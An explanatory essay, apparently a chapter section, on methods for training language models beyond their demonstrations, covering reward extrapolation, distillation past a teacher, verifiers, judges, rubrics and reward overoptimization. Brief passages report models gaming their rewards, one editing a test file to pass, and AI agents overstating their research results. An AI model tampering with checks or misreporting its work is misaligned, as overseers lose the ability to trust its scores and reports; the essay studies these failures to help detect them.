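Promotion makes the policy's rare successes common. If a perfect judge keeps the best of four answers from the strong model, 97% of the new references will be better answers, compared with 60% of the model's ordinary output. But selection cannot supply an answer the policy never gives. Further progress depends on the policy finding new answers as it changes, so Zhu and colleagues also reward their learner for behaving differently from its past attempts.

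### Giving the demonstrator AI help

The demonstrator can improve too. In iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed, a person works with the current model to produce answers that neither could produce alone:

1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the results.
2. The model trains to give the combined answer directly.
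3. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

The training can still be plain imitation. The policy doesn't overtake its demonstrator in the usual way, because improving the policy also improves the help the demonstrator gets.

This requires a person and a model together to do better than the model alone. HealthBench's physicians did not improve on the newer models' replies, but they were editing finished replies. Splitting up a question might give people a more useful role.

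Splitting a question also creates more places for errors. If an answer depends on ten smaller answers and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent. The person would have to catch most of these errors before the model learns from the result. Some tasks may not divide neatly, for instance when a good answer depends on seeing the whole problem at once.

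### How errors build up over rounds

A better answer can become a reference only if a reward model, a verifier or a person identifies it as better. If that judgement is consistently wrong in some way, repeated rounds of replacement can make a rare fault common.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain an invented statistic, and the judge scores these above all other answers. The developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate the selected answers. The share of the policy's answers that contain an invented statistic rises to 15% after one round and 92% after two. The judge's scores rise throughout, so the developer can't detect the problem from them.

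Random errors are less dangerous because they raise the scores of different faults each time and tend to cancel out over many prompts. A simulator's score or thorough software tests are also less prone to this problem than a reward model trained on people's preferences. For open-ended writing, a developer usually has only such a reward model or another language model.

Filtering is safer than promotion in that it cannot add a fault that no reference contained. A bad filter can still concentrate the worst of the original references, as in the example with the overrated answers. Morimura and colleagues similarly argue for filtering over methods that train on newly generated answers, because those methods depend more on the reward model's accuracy.

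A developer who promotes the policy's answers to references can keep a sample of the original references out of training. After each round, people can compare the new policy's answers with these references and with the previous policy's answers, without knowing which is which. If the judge's scores rise but people no longer prefer the new answers, the developer should return to the last good version and correct the judge before promoting more answers.

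## Extrapolating a reward past the best reference

Unlike promoting better answers to references, reward extrapolation doesn't require anyone to find a better answer first. It compares behaviours of different quality, such as a beginner's game and an intermediate player's, infers what separates them, and rewards the policy for moving further in that direction. This can take the policy past every reference in the dataset if the inferred direction is right, but takes it further the wrong way if not.

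Much of the evidence comes from robots and video games, where researchers can hide the true score during training, then use it to check whether the policy beat its demonstrators.

### Features known to be good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the learner knows which features of behaviour are good but not how much each one matters. In driving, the features might be speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Write μ(π) for the list of feature totals that policy π collects over time, and w for the unknown weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). The learner looks for the policy that achieves

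v* = max over π, min over w of: w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert).

The inner minimum picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the expert. Suppose the expert totals 0.6 on speed and 0.5 on safety, and some other policy totals 0.7 and 0.6. That policy is better by 0.1 under any weights, so v* is at least 0.1. Syed and Schapire guarantee, with high probability, that

value of the learned policy ≥ value of the expert + v* − ε,

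where the error ε shrinks with more demonstrations and more computation. They also show that v* is never negative, so the learner does at least about as well as the expert.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. It returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

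In a driving simulator, one expert drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. An earlier algorithm that matches the expert's feature totals copied both the speed and the collisions. Syed and Schapire's algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road. Given this expert, Syed and Schapire's algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road, which is also how it drove with no expert.

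All the improvement over the expert comes from knowing the sign of each feature. A developer who isn't sure whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative, but v* is then zero and the learner only mimics the expert. Accuracy clearly improves a written answer, but length or a confident tone can help one answer and hurt another.

### Demonstrations the policy has already beaten

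Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, also start from known features, here costs such as time or fuel. They assume that the demonstrations vary in quality and look for behaviour that is better than all of them on every cost. For each cost and each demonstration, the policy pays a penalty called subdominance:

max(0, α · (policy's cost − demonstration's cost) + β).

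α sets the scale of the penalty, and β sets the margin by which the policy must beat a demonstration to avoid it. With both at 1, a policy that takes 10 minutes incurs a penalty of 2 against a demonstration that took 9 minutes, and no penalty against one that took 12. The slower demonstration has no further influence on training, so the best demonstrations largely determine what the policy learns.

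A matching objective would keep pulling the policy back towards the 12-minute demonstration. Subdominance doesn't, but it stops rewarding improvement once the policy beats every demonstration by the margin.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses the same penalty with a more modest aim. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing hard decisions settle for behaviour that is good enough. The demonstrator's standard is unknown, but their own demonstration presumably met it. If so, a policy that does at least as well as the demonstration under every cost function the demonstrator might have also meets it. The method needs no rankings or other labels, but the class of cost functions it considers must include the demonstrator's.

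### T-REX and ranked demonstrations

Often nobody can list the relevant features, but people can say which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learn a reward from such rankings. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best.
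2. The program cuts short clips from pairs of demonstrations and trains a network to give a higher total reward to the clip from the better one.
3. A policy learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the network's reward, without seeing the true score.

The network r(s) gives a reward to each state s, such as a few frames of a video game. With R for the sum over a clip, the loss on a pair is

loss = −log [exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse))],

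which is DPO's Bradley–Terry loss applied to the clips' totals. It falls as the better clip's lead grows.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older way of inferring a reward from behaviour, usually looks for one that makes the demonstrations close to optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets that condition because it makes all behaviour equally good. T-REX looks for a reward that scores better demonstrations above worse ones, so none of them has to be good.

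In the video game Breakout, for example, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Suppose three demonstrations clear 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A network that rewards each cleared brick fits the ranking, and would score a game with 100 cleared bricks above all three. But if the better players also lasted longer, a network that rewards each second of play fits the ranking equally well. The network could therefore learn either reward, and reinforcement learning will maximise whichever one it learns.

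For most games, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from different checkpoints of a partly trained agent and ranked them by true score. They masked the score and number of lives on the screen. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX and with GAIL, which learned from 10 demonstrations by the checkpoint that produced the best one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
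| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than twice as high in four. Each T-REX score is the average from the best of three training runs, which slightly overstates the method's performance, but not enough to explain gaps this large. The demonstrations were also poor, which left much room for improvement.

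Brown and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true scores of playthroughs much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Pong, the network had learned to reward long games with no clear winner. In Hero, the learned reward was useless, and the policy scored nothing. Q*bert shows that a high score doesn't prove the learned reward was right. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly there too, and the policy got its enormous total by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

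T-REX tolerates some errors in the rankings. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. For the Atari games, paid online workers compared videos of the demonstrations and ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX trained on their judgements outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. It also worked on the robot tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations only by when the agent had produced them, assuming that a learner improves with practice.

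### D-REX and rankings made by adding noise

Three of the same researchers then automated the ranking with a method called D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation). In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then deliberately make it worse by adding random actions. At noise level 0.25, it takes a random action a quarter of the time. The program ranks attempts with less noise above attempts with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

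They also prove a condition under which a policy trained on an inferred reward is certain to beat the demonstrator:

best possible score − demonstrator's score > policy mismatch + 2 · (largest reward error) / (1 − γ).

The policy mismatch is the largest difference between the feature totals of the trained policy and the best possible policy. The reward error is the difference between the inferred and the true reward in a state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible score is 100. An inferred reward that is never off by more than 0.01 contributes 2 to the right-hand side. With no policy mismatch, the condition holds if the demonstrator falls more than 2 points short of the best possible score.

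The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a developer can't check it without knowing the true reward. It still shows why good demonstrators are harder to beat, since the gap on the left shrinks as they improve. The reward error on the right is the maximum over all states, including those that no demonstration reached, and a policy that outperforms its demonstrators is likely to reach such states.

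D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It scored 77% higher on Hopper and 418% higher on HalfCheetah. The average gain in Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5, against 3.7 for the demonstrations. To check whether D-REX had only learned to stay alive, Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every step survived. Those agents did worse than D-REX in every game but Pong.

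Adding noise shows a useful direction only if it damages the qualities people care about. A language model that picks a quarter of its tokens at random writes gibberish. A reward learned by ranking ordinary answers above gibberish would favor fluent text but do little to distinguish an excellent answer from a competent one.

### Demonstrators held back by their controls

Sometimes the demonstrator knows what to achieve but can't show the best way to do it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a joystick that moves a robot arm only within a plane, although the arm can move in more dimensions. A robot that copied the expert's actions would also copy the detours that the joystick forces the expert to take.

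Li and colleagues use the demonstrations to infer a reward that measures progress on the task. The reward depends only on the robot's state, so a shorter route can earn the same progress in less time. For states the demonstrations never reached, the robot estimates the reward by interpolating over time. A real robot arm completed a task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than with plain imitation.

Here, the order of events within each demonstration indicates the direction of improvement, because later states are usually closer to the goal. This suits tasks with a clear end point. It suits essays less well, because a paragraph near the end isn't better than one near the start just because it comes later.

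### DITTO and the claim that it extrapolates

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, apply a related idea to language models. Their method, DITTO (demonstration iterated task optimization), adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, the model repeatedly writes new answers to the same prompts. The training program assumes the ranking

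demonstrations > latest answers > earlier answers > first answers

and trains on pairs from it with DPO. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against one of the latest answers, 20% set a demonstration against an older answer, and 10% set a later answer against an earlier one.

Only the last 10% of the pairs could push the policy past the demonstrations. In the other 90%, the reference is always the chosen answer, as in SPIN. Suppose the strong model from the running example starts this training. Before its answers change, better answers make up 60% of the rejected side but only 15% of the chosen side, so DPO makes them rarer. Ranking later answers above earlier ones then adds to the harm, because it rewards the policy for continuing to get worse. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee improvement from one round to the next, though they usually saw it.

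They also argue that DITTO can exceed the demonstrator, and give a condition that guarantees it. Write π* for the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, J* for its reward minus its penalty, α for the weight of the penalty, and π for the policy DITTO learns. The condition is

J* − demonstrations' average reward > α · KL(π ‖ π*) − α · KL(π ‖ π₀).

This condition restates the conclusion. The exact solution for the best policy implies that any policy's average reward equals J* − α · KL(π ‖ π*) + α · KL(π ‖ π₀). Substituting that into the condition reduces it to "the policy's average reward is higher than the demonstrations'". The condition is therefore true whenever DITTO beats its demonstrations, but it gives no reason to expect that DITTO will. Shaikh and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy earns the highest possible average reward. Under that assumption,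 the learned policy could beat the demonstrations only if their average reward happened to be below the expert's.

The experiments don't show whether DITTO can exceed its reference answers, because they measure resemblance. GPT-4 compared texts from different methods and picked the one more like a held-out text by the same author. DITTO won 77% of these comparisons on average, supervised fine-tuning 65% and SPIN 57%. In a study with 16 people who supplied their own emails, participants chose DITTO's drafts 69% of the time and supervised fine-tuning's 56%, but they never compared the drafts with their own emails. When Shaikh and colleagues dropped the pairs that rank later answers above earlier ones, the win rate fell only from 70.1% to 68.1%. DITTO looks like a good way to match someone's style from little data, and a matching objective suits that task.

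### Going past a teacher model

If the demonstrator is a language model whose probabilities are available, a developer can calculate the direction instead of learning it. In on-policy distillation, the policy (the student) writes answers, and a usually stronger model (the teacher) assigns a probability to each token. The student trains to minimise KL(π ‖ T), where T is the teacher's distribution, so it ends up matching the teacher.

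Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite this objective with a third model, the base π₀, which is usually the student's own starting model. Adding and subtracting log π₀ gives

−KL(π ‖ T) = average of log(T / π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀).

Distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is high for tokens that the teacher uses more than the base does. Yang and colleagues multiply this reward by a factor λ. The best policy is then proportional to

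π₀ · (T / π₀)^λ.

At λ = 1, the formula gives the teacher. For λ between 0 and 1, the result lies between the base and the teacher, and for λ above 1, it continues past the teacher in the same direction. The formula has the same form as SPIN's update, but λ here corresponds to 1/λ in SPIN. Yang and colleagues use the name ExOPD for the version with λ above 1.

In the running example, take the weak model as the base and the demonstrator as the teacher:

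| λ | Poor (4) | Reference-grade (7) | Better (9) | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak model) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| 1 (demonstrator) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 7.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 7.21 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8.08 |

Nearly all of the early gain comes from removing poor answers, which the demonstrator gives only a fifth as often as the weak model does. That ratio is a strong signal. The demonstrator gives better answers 2 times as often as the weak model and reference-grade answers 1.78 times as often, so the ratios only weakly distinguish these two kinds of answer. If the weak model gave the better answer 6% of the time and the reference-grade one 44%, the ratios would be 1.67 and 1.82. Extrapolation would then favour the reference-grade answer, and mean quality would end at 7.0 for a very large λ.

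Yang and colleagues tested ExOPD with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one copy of the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled these teachers back into the original. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
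| Teacher for that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student after distillation, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student after distillation, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| One student from both teachers, λ = 1 | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| One student from both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

The student scored one or two points higher than its teachers. Stopping the mathematics teacher's training too early doesn't fully explain the gap, since another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought that teacher only to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% after 50 steps of ExOPD. However, Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the gains slightly. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall.

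The direction in these runs also came from a good source, because the teachers had learned from rewards for correct answers and passing tests. The change from base to teacher was therefore mostly towards correctness. A teacher that had only imitated stored answers would give a direction reflecting whatever those answers happened to have in common.

When the teacher was a separate 30-billion-parameter model, ExOPD raised the 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics average from 42.6% with plain distillation to 45.3%, still far below the teacher's 59.7%. A large model differs from a small one in many ways besides what it learned in its final training. In experiments with other models, Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of that training by using the teacher's own earlier version as the base. This gave better results, but developers often don't have access to that version.

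### When extrapolation amplifies the teacher's errors

When λ is above 1, the formula makes anything the teacher does more often than the base model even more common, whether it is a skill or a mistake.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this with planted errors. They trained teachers to score eight items in a list but to close the list after the seventh about 20% of the time, a mistake the students almost never made. They then trained students on the students' own answers for 42 steps with one of two objectives. Minimising KL(T ‖ π), the direction used in supervised fine-tuning, raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points. Minimising KL(π ‖ T), the direction Yang and colleagues extrapolate, raised them by less than 0.05 points.

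The two objectives have the same optimum but can approach it at very different speeds. Under KL(π ‖ T), the push on a token is proportional to how often the student already produces it. Li and colleagues calculate that, for a student that makes the error 0.07% of the time, the initial push is about 50 times weaker than under KL(T ‖ π). Training speeds didn't follow the calculation closely, but another experiment supports the explanation. When they enlarged the updates at the point where the list should continue, and changed nothing else, the students learned the error.

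The protection is temporary. With five times as much training, one Qwen3 student acquired the error in three of eight runs. A student that already made the error in just over 0.1% of its answers acquired it within the original 42 steps.

Extrapolation with λ = 1.4 rarely caused the error in students that never made it, but made it much more common in students that already did. One student started with an error rate of 1.3%. Plain distillation raised it to roughly the teacher's rate of 20%, and extrapolation raised it to nearly 50%. Yang and colleagues' formula predicts about 43%, so this is roughly what optimizing the objective should produce. Another student often continued past the end of the list, and its teacher taught it to stop. With extrapolation, that student closed the list early about 95% of the time.

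On Qwen3, these errors were easy to miss because the model's most likely answer stayed correct while sampled answers contained them. Developers should therefore check a distilled model on sampled answers. A rare improvement may spread as slowly as a rare error, but Li and colleagues tested only errors.

### When the direction tracks style or length

Teachers differ from their students in wording and formatting as well as in skill. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 student solve mathematics problems and compared its token probabilities with a larger teacher's. The average difference was 3.5 times as large on style tokens, such as answer labels and linking phrases, as on mathematical tokens, such as numbers and operators, so the average style token got a much stronger push. Mathematical tokens still made up more of the total difference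 because they were about eight times as common.

ExOPD beat plain distillation on six mathematics benchmarks in four of Fang and colleagues' five teacher-student pairings. In the fifth, the teacher came from a different model family, MiMo, and extrapolation lowered the average from 50.7% to 44.4%. A teacher from another family is likely to differ from the student in more ways unrelated to mathematics, such as style, but the experiment doesn't show that style caused the loss.

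Their method, SD-OPD, sets the size of each update by how far the student has already moved from its pretrained version, and updates only where the teacher agrees on the direction. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 76.1%, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Without the teacher's agreement, a smaller student that extended its own past changes ended up writing answers of 5 to 13 tokens and got every problem wrong.

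Extrapolation can also exaggerate a difference in length that has no bearing on quality. If 50% of a base model's answers are long and 80% of the teacher's are, extrapolation gives 85% long answers at λ = 1.25 and 94% at λ = 2. Yang and colleagues saw answers grow longer as λ rose. When Li and colleagues repeated a version of the mathematics experiment, a larger λ reduced accuracy with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer but raised it with a limit of 32,000.

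### When the base is already better than the teacher

If the strong model is the base and the demonstrator is the teacher, moving from the base toward the teacher lowers quality. As with SPIN, the strong model can end up worse than the demonstrator, with a mean quality of 6.80 at λ = 1.25. A blind comparison of the teacher with the base would reveal the problem before training, whereas the teacher's reputation or size would not.

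Using the weak model as the base instead, while still training the strong model, doesn't solve this. The best policy depends on the base and the teacher but not on where the student started, so at λ = 1.25 the strong model would end up at 7.03.

A developer could instead take the reward from the two weaker models and keep the KL penalty centred on the strong one. The best policy would then be proportional to

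strong model · (demonstrator / weak model),

and mean quality would rise from 8.05 to 8.29, even though both models that define the reward are worse than the one in training. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement. It relies on the difference between weak and competent answers still pointing the right way among good ones. With the less favourable ratios of 1.67 and 1.82, the reward would slightly favour reference-grade answers over better ones, but mean quality would still reach 8.20 because almost all the poor answers would disappear.

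## Scoring answers with a verifier or an independent judge

A developer can score the quality of each answer directly, with a program, a trained model or a list of criteria, instead of inferring the direction of improvement. The reference answer also gets a score, and the policy's answers can score higher. How far the policy can improve depends on the accuracy of the scores, which is hardest to check for answers better than any people have written.

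### Reward models and their zero point

A reward model learns from people's comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model trains on each pair with the same Bradley–Terry loss as T-REX. If one answer scores 1.1 higher than another, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers it is 75%.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and someone has to choose the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the demonstrations average zero, but the loss still allows other answers to score higher. The shift doesn't change the best policy, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

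In the running example, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would give −2.9 to a poor answer, +0.1 to a reference-grade one and +2.1 to a better one. With β = 1, the strong model's share of better answers would rise from 0.60 to 0.93, and its mean quality from 8.05 to 8.85. Full training under a matching objective would lower its mean quality to 6.9.

Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among versions of their supervised model. The supervised model's loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass over the data, but further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings, so choosing by loss would have ended training too soon.

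Scores far above zero are less reliable. Most of the comparisons were between answers from supervised models, which imitate the demonstrations, so the reward model had probably seen few answers much better than the demonstrations. The contractors also agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data keeps up as the policy improves.

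### Asking which answer is better

A judge that compares two answers can learn to pick the better one or to pick the reference. The table shows the rewards that the strong model's answers receive in each case. The top row repeats the rewards from the ideal judge in adversarial training. The other rows are for a judge that always recognises the better answer, with a win scored as 1 and a tie as ½.

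| | Poor (4) | Reference-grade (7) | Better (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained to find the reference | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Judge of quality, compared with a reference answer | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Judge of quality, compared with another of the model's answers | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

A judge of quality gives the best answer the highest reward, whichever answers it is compared with. But a fixed set of references becomes less useful as the policy improves, because once the policy beats them almost every time, comparisons with them show little about which of its answers are best. Suppose the strong model occasionally writes an answer of quality 10. Compared with the references, that answer gets a reward of 1.00, and an answer of quality 9 gets 0.95. Compared with the model's other answers, the 10 still gets 1.00, but the 9 gets only 0.70.

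### Verifiers that need no stored answer

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without a reference solution. To test a sorting program, the verifier can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A proof checker such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, given the statement to prove but no existing proof. In both cases the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a policy can earn the full reward on a problem that no demonstrator has solved.

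A pass-or-fail reward treats all correct answers alike. If speed also matters, the developer can multiply the result by

reference program's running time / new program's running time.

A correct program as fast as the reference then scores 1, and one that is four times as fast scores 4.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an evaluation with this kind of open-ended scale. AI agents had to invent a machine learning technique, and their score was its improvement as a percentage of the improvement from a human-written method that the models had never seen. A technique better than the human one would have scored above 100%. The best agents reached 15%, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. Owen and Bye add in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to measure results instead of relying on the agents' reports.

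In another project, at Anthropic, agents searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception in small models, and their methods were scored on safety benchmarks. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. A method can score well on a benchmark by exploiting its quirks, so the team also tested this one in a separate audit with long conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large, and it still worked.

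Software tests leave gaps that training can exploit. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests 60% of the time, but 100 tests less than 1% of the time. One that fails on 0.1% of inputs still passes 100 tests 90% of the time. The policy may also tamper with the tests, as Damani and colleagues' model did when it edited the test file. A proof checker rules out gaps in the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

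### The policy's own answers as temporary references

No program can test whether a story is good, so in *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that compares two texts to train a policy on Chinese writing tasks. The judge, built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. It was trained on about 10,000 pairs with known preferences. It received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with smaller rewards when the two scores were close.

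The policy then trains as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, for example 16.
2. The program picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares every answer in the group with it.
4. An answer earns +1 if it scores higher than the temporary reference, and −1 otherwise.
5. The program drops the prompt if the results are too one-sided. With 16 answers, this means that at least 13 earned the same reward.

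Jia and colleagues considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference, but decided against it because the policy would soon produce better ones. A fresh sample is always about as good as the current policy, so comparisons with it stay informative.

The drawback is that roughly half the answers win at any stage of training, so the average reward can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving. Jia and colleagues instead measured progress with WritingBench, a public benchmark, and with a separate reward model trained on human preferences about their own test prompts. The table gives both scores for a base model and a supervised model, before and after training with either an ordinary reward model or the pairwise judge.

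| | WritingBench | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised model, ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Supervised model, pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

A model whose answers had largely turned into gibberish got the highest WritingBench score. When trained with the ordinary reward model, the base model also learned to append explanations of how well it had met the request. These explanations were on average seven times as long as Writing-Zero's.

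People also compared some of the answers. In 166 comparisons, they preferred the supervised model after training with the pairwise judge 47 times, preferred the same model before that training 13 times, and called the rest ties. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 60%. It also beat the version trained with the ordinary reward model 28 times to 18, but that difference could be chance.

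Surprisingly, the pairwise judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model. On two in-house tests, it agreed with people's preferences 55% and 58% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for the reward model. Its errors may have been harder for a policy to exploit, which a test on ordinary answers wouldn't show. But the runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the judge may not have caused the better results. None of the comparisons involved human writing, so they don't show whether the policy surpassed any reference answers.

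### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, each worth some number of points. A person or a model checks which ones an answer meets, and

score = points earned / points available.

Whether a rubric caps scores at the level of the reference depends on where its criteria come from. Suppose a developer writes one from the reference "take the tablets with food", with 2 points for saying to take the tablets and 3 for saying to take them with food. The reference scores 5 out of 5. An answer that adds the warning about grapefruit juice also scores 5, and "take the tablets without food" scores 2. This is much better than ROUGE-L, which rewarded the dangerous answer more than the improved one. But no answer can score higher than the reference, so the objective is still capped.

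The cap does less harm than a matching objective would. If reference-grade and better answers both meet every criterion, the strong model reaches a mean quality of 8.26, the same as with an answer key that accepts both. A rubric that also required the reference's outline or particular examples would take points from better answers that used another approach.

Epoch AI uses a capped rubric to test AI on Epoch's own work, though for evaluation rather than training. Hong and colleagues set 100% at the standard they expect of an employee, so work well above that standard would score no higher than work that just meets it. Leading models scored 65%, so the cap did not affect the ranking.

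Experts who write grading criteria from their knowledge of the task can describe a better answer than any they would write themselves. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, and their own unaided replies scored lower than the models'. Such a rubric still has a maximum score, so it can't rank the answers that reach it. A developer could then ask experts what makes the best of those answers better than the rest and turn their reasons into new criteria.

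### When the score rises and quality falls

Every method here except scoring with a sound verifier optimises an imperfect measure of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As the optimisation got stronger, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

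When a program kept the best of several samples, the change in the large model's score followed the formula

gain = s · (a − b · s),

where s is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at s = a/(2b) and has vanished at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log s in place of the s inside the brackets. Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. A KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the start, so it worked much like stopping early.

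Adding one fault to the running example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the strong model gives a flattering but useless answer once in 10,000 attempts. The answer's true quality is 2, but the reward model scores it as 12 and scores every other answer correctly. The table shows how the best policy changes as the KL penalty weakens.

| β | Share of useless answers | Reward model's average score | True mean quality |
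|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 8.86 | 8.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 11.36 | 3.50 |

The reward model's score tracks answer quality until about β = 1. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while quality falls sharply. A developer who checked the reward model only on answers from before training would almost certainly miss this fault, because a sample of 1,000 would include an answer that reveals it less than 10% of the time.

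A judge can also become less accurate simply because models have improved since someone calibrated it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge whether freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were as good as a professional's. The developers set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of older models' projects, in line with human evaluators. On newer models it was far too generous:

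| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge recognised every real success, it must have passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failed projects and 11% of Opus 4.8's, compared with about 3% at most for the older models. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be more useful for tracking relative progress than for deciding whether a model works at a professional's level.

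The errors arise partly because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents often struggle to operate the software needed to do so.

### Judging research ideas

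The hardest answers to judge are those whose quality becomes clear only much later, if at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, using only judgements that the researchers had marked as confident.

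They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the strongest models on other tasks.

With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results show little sign that this kind of judgement has improved along with general ability.

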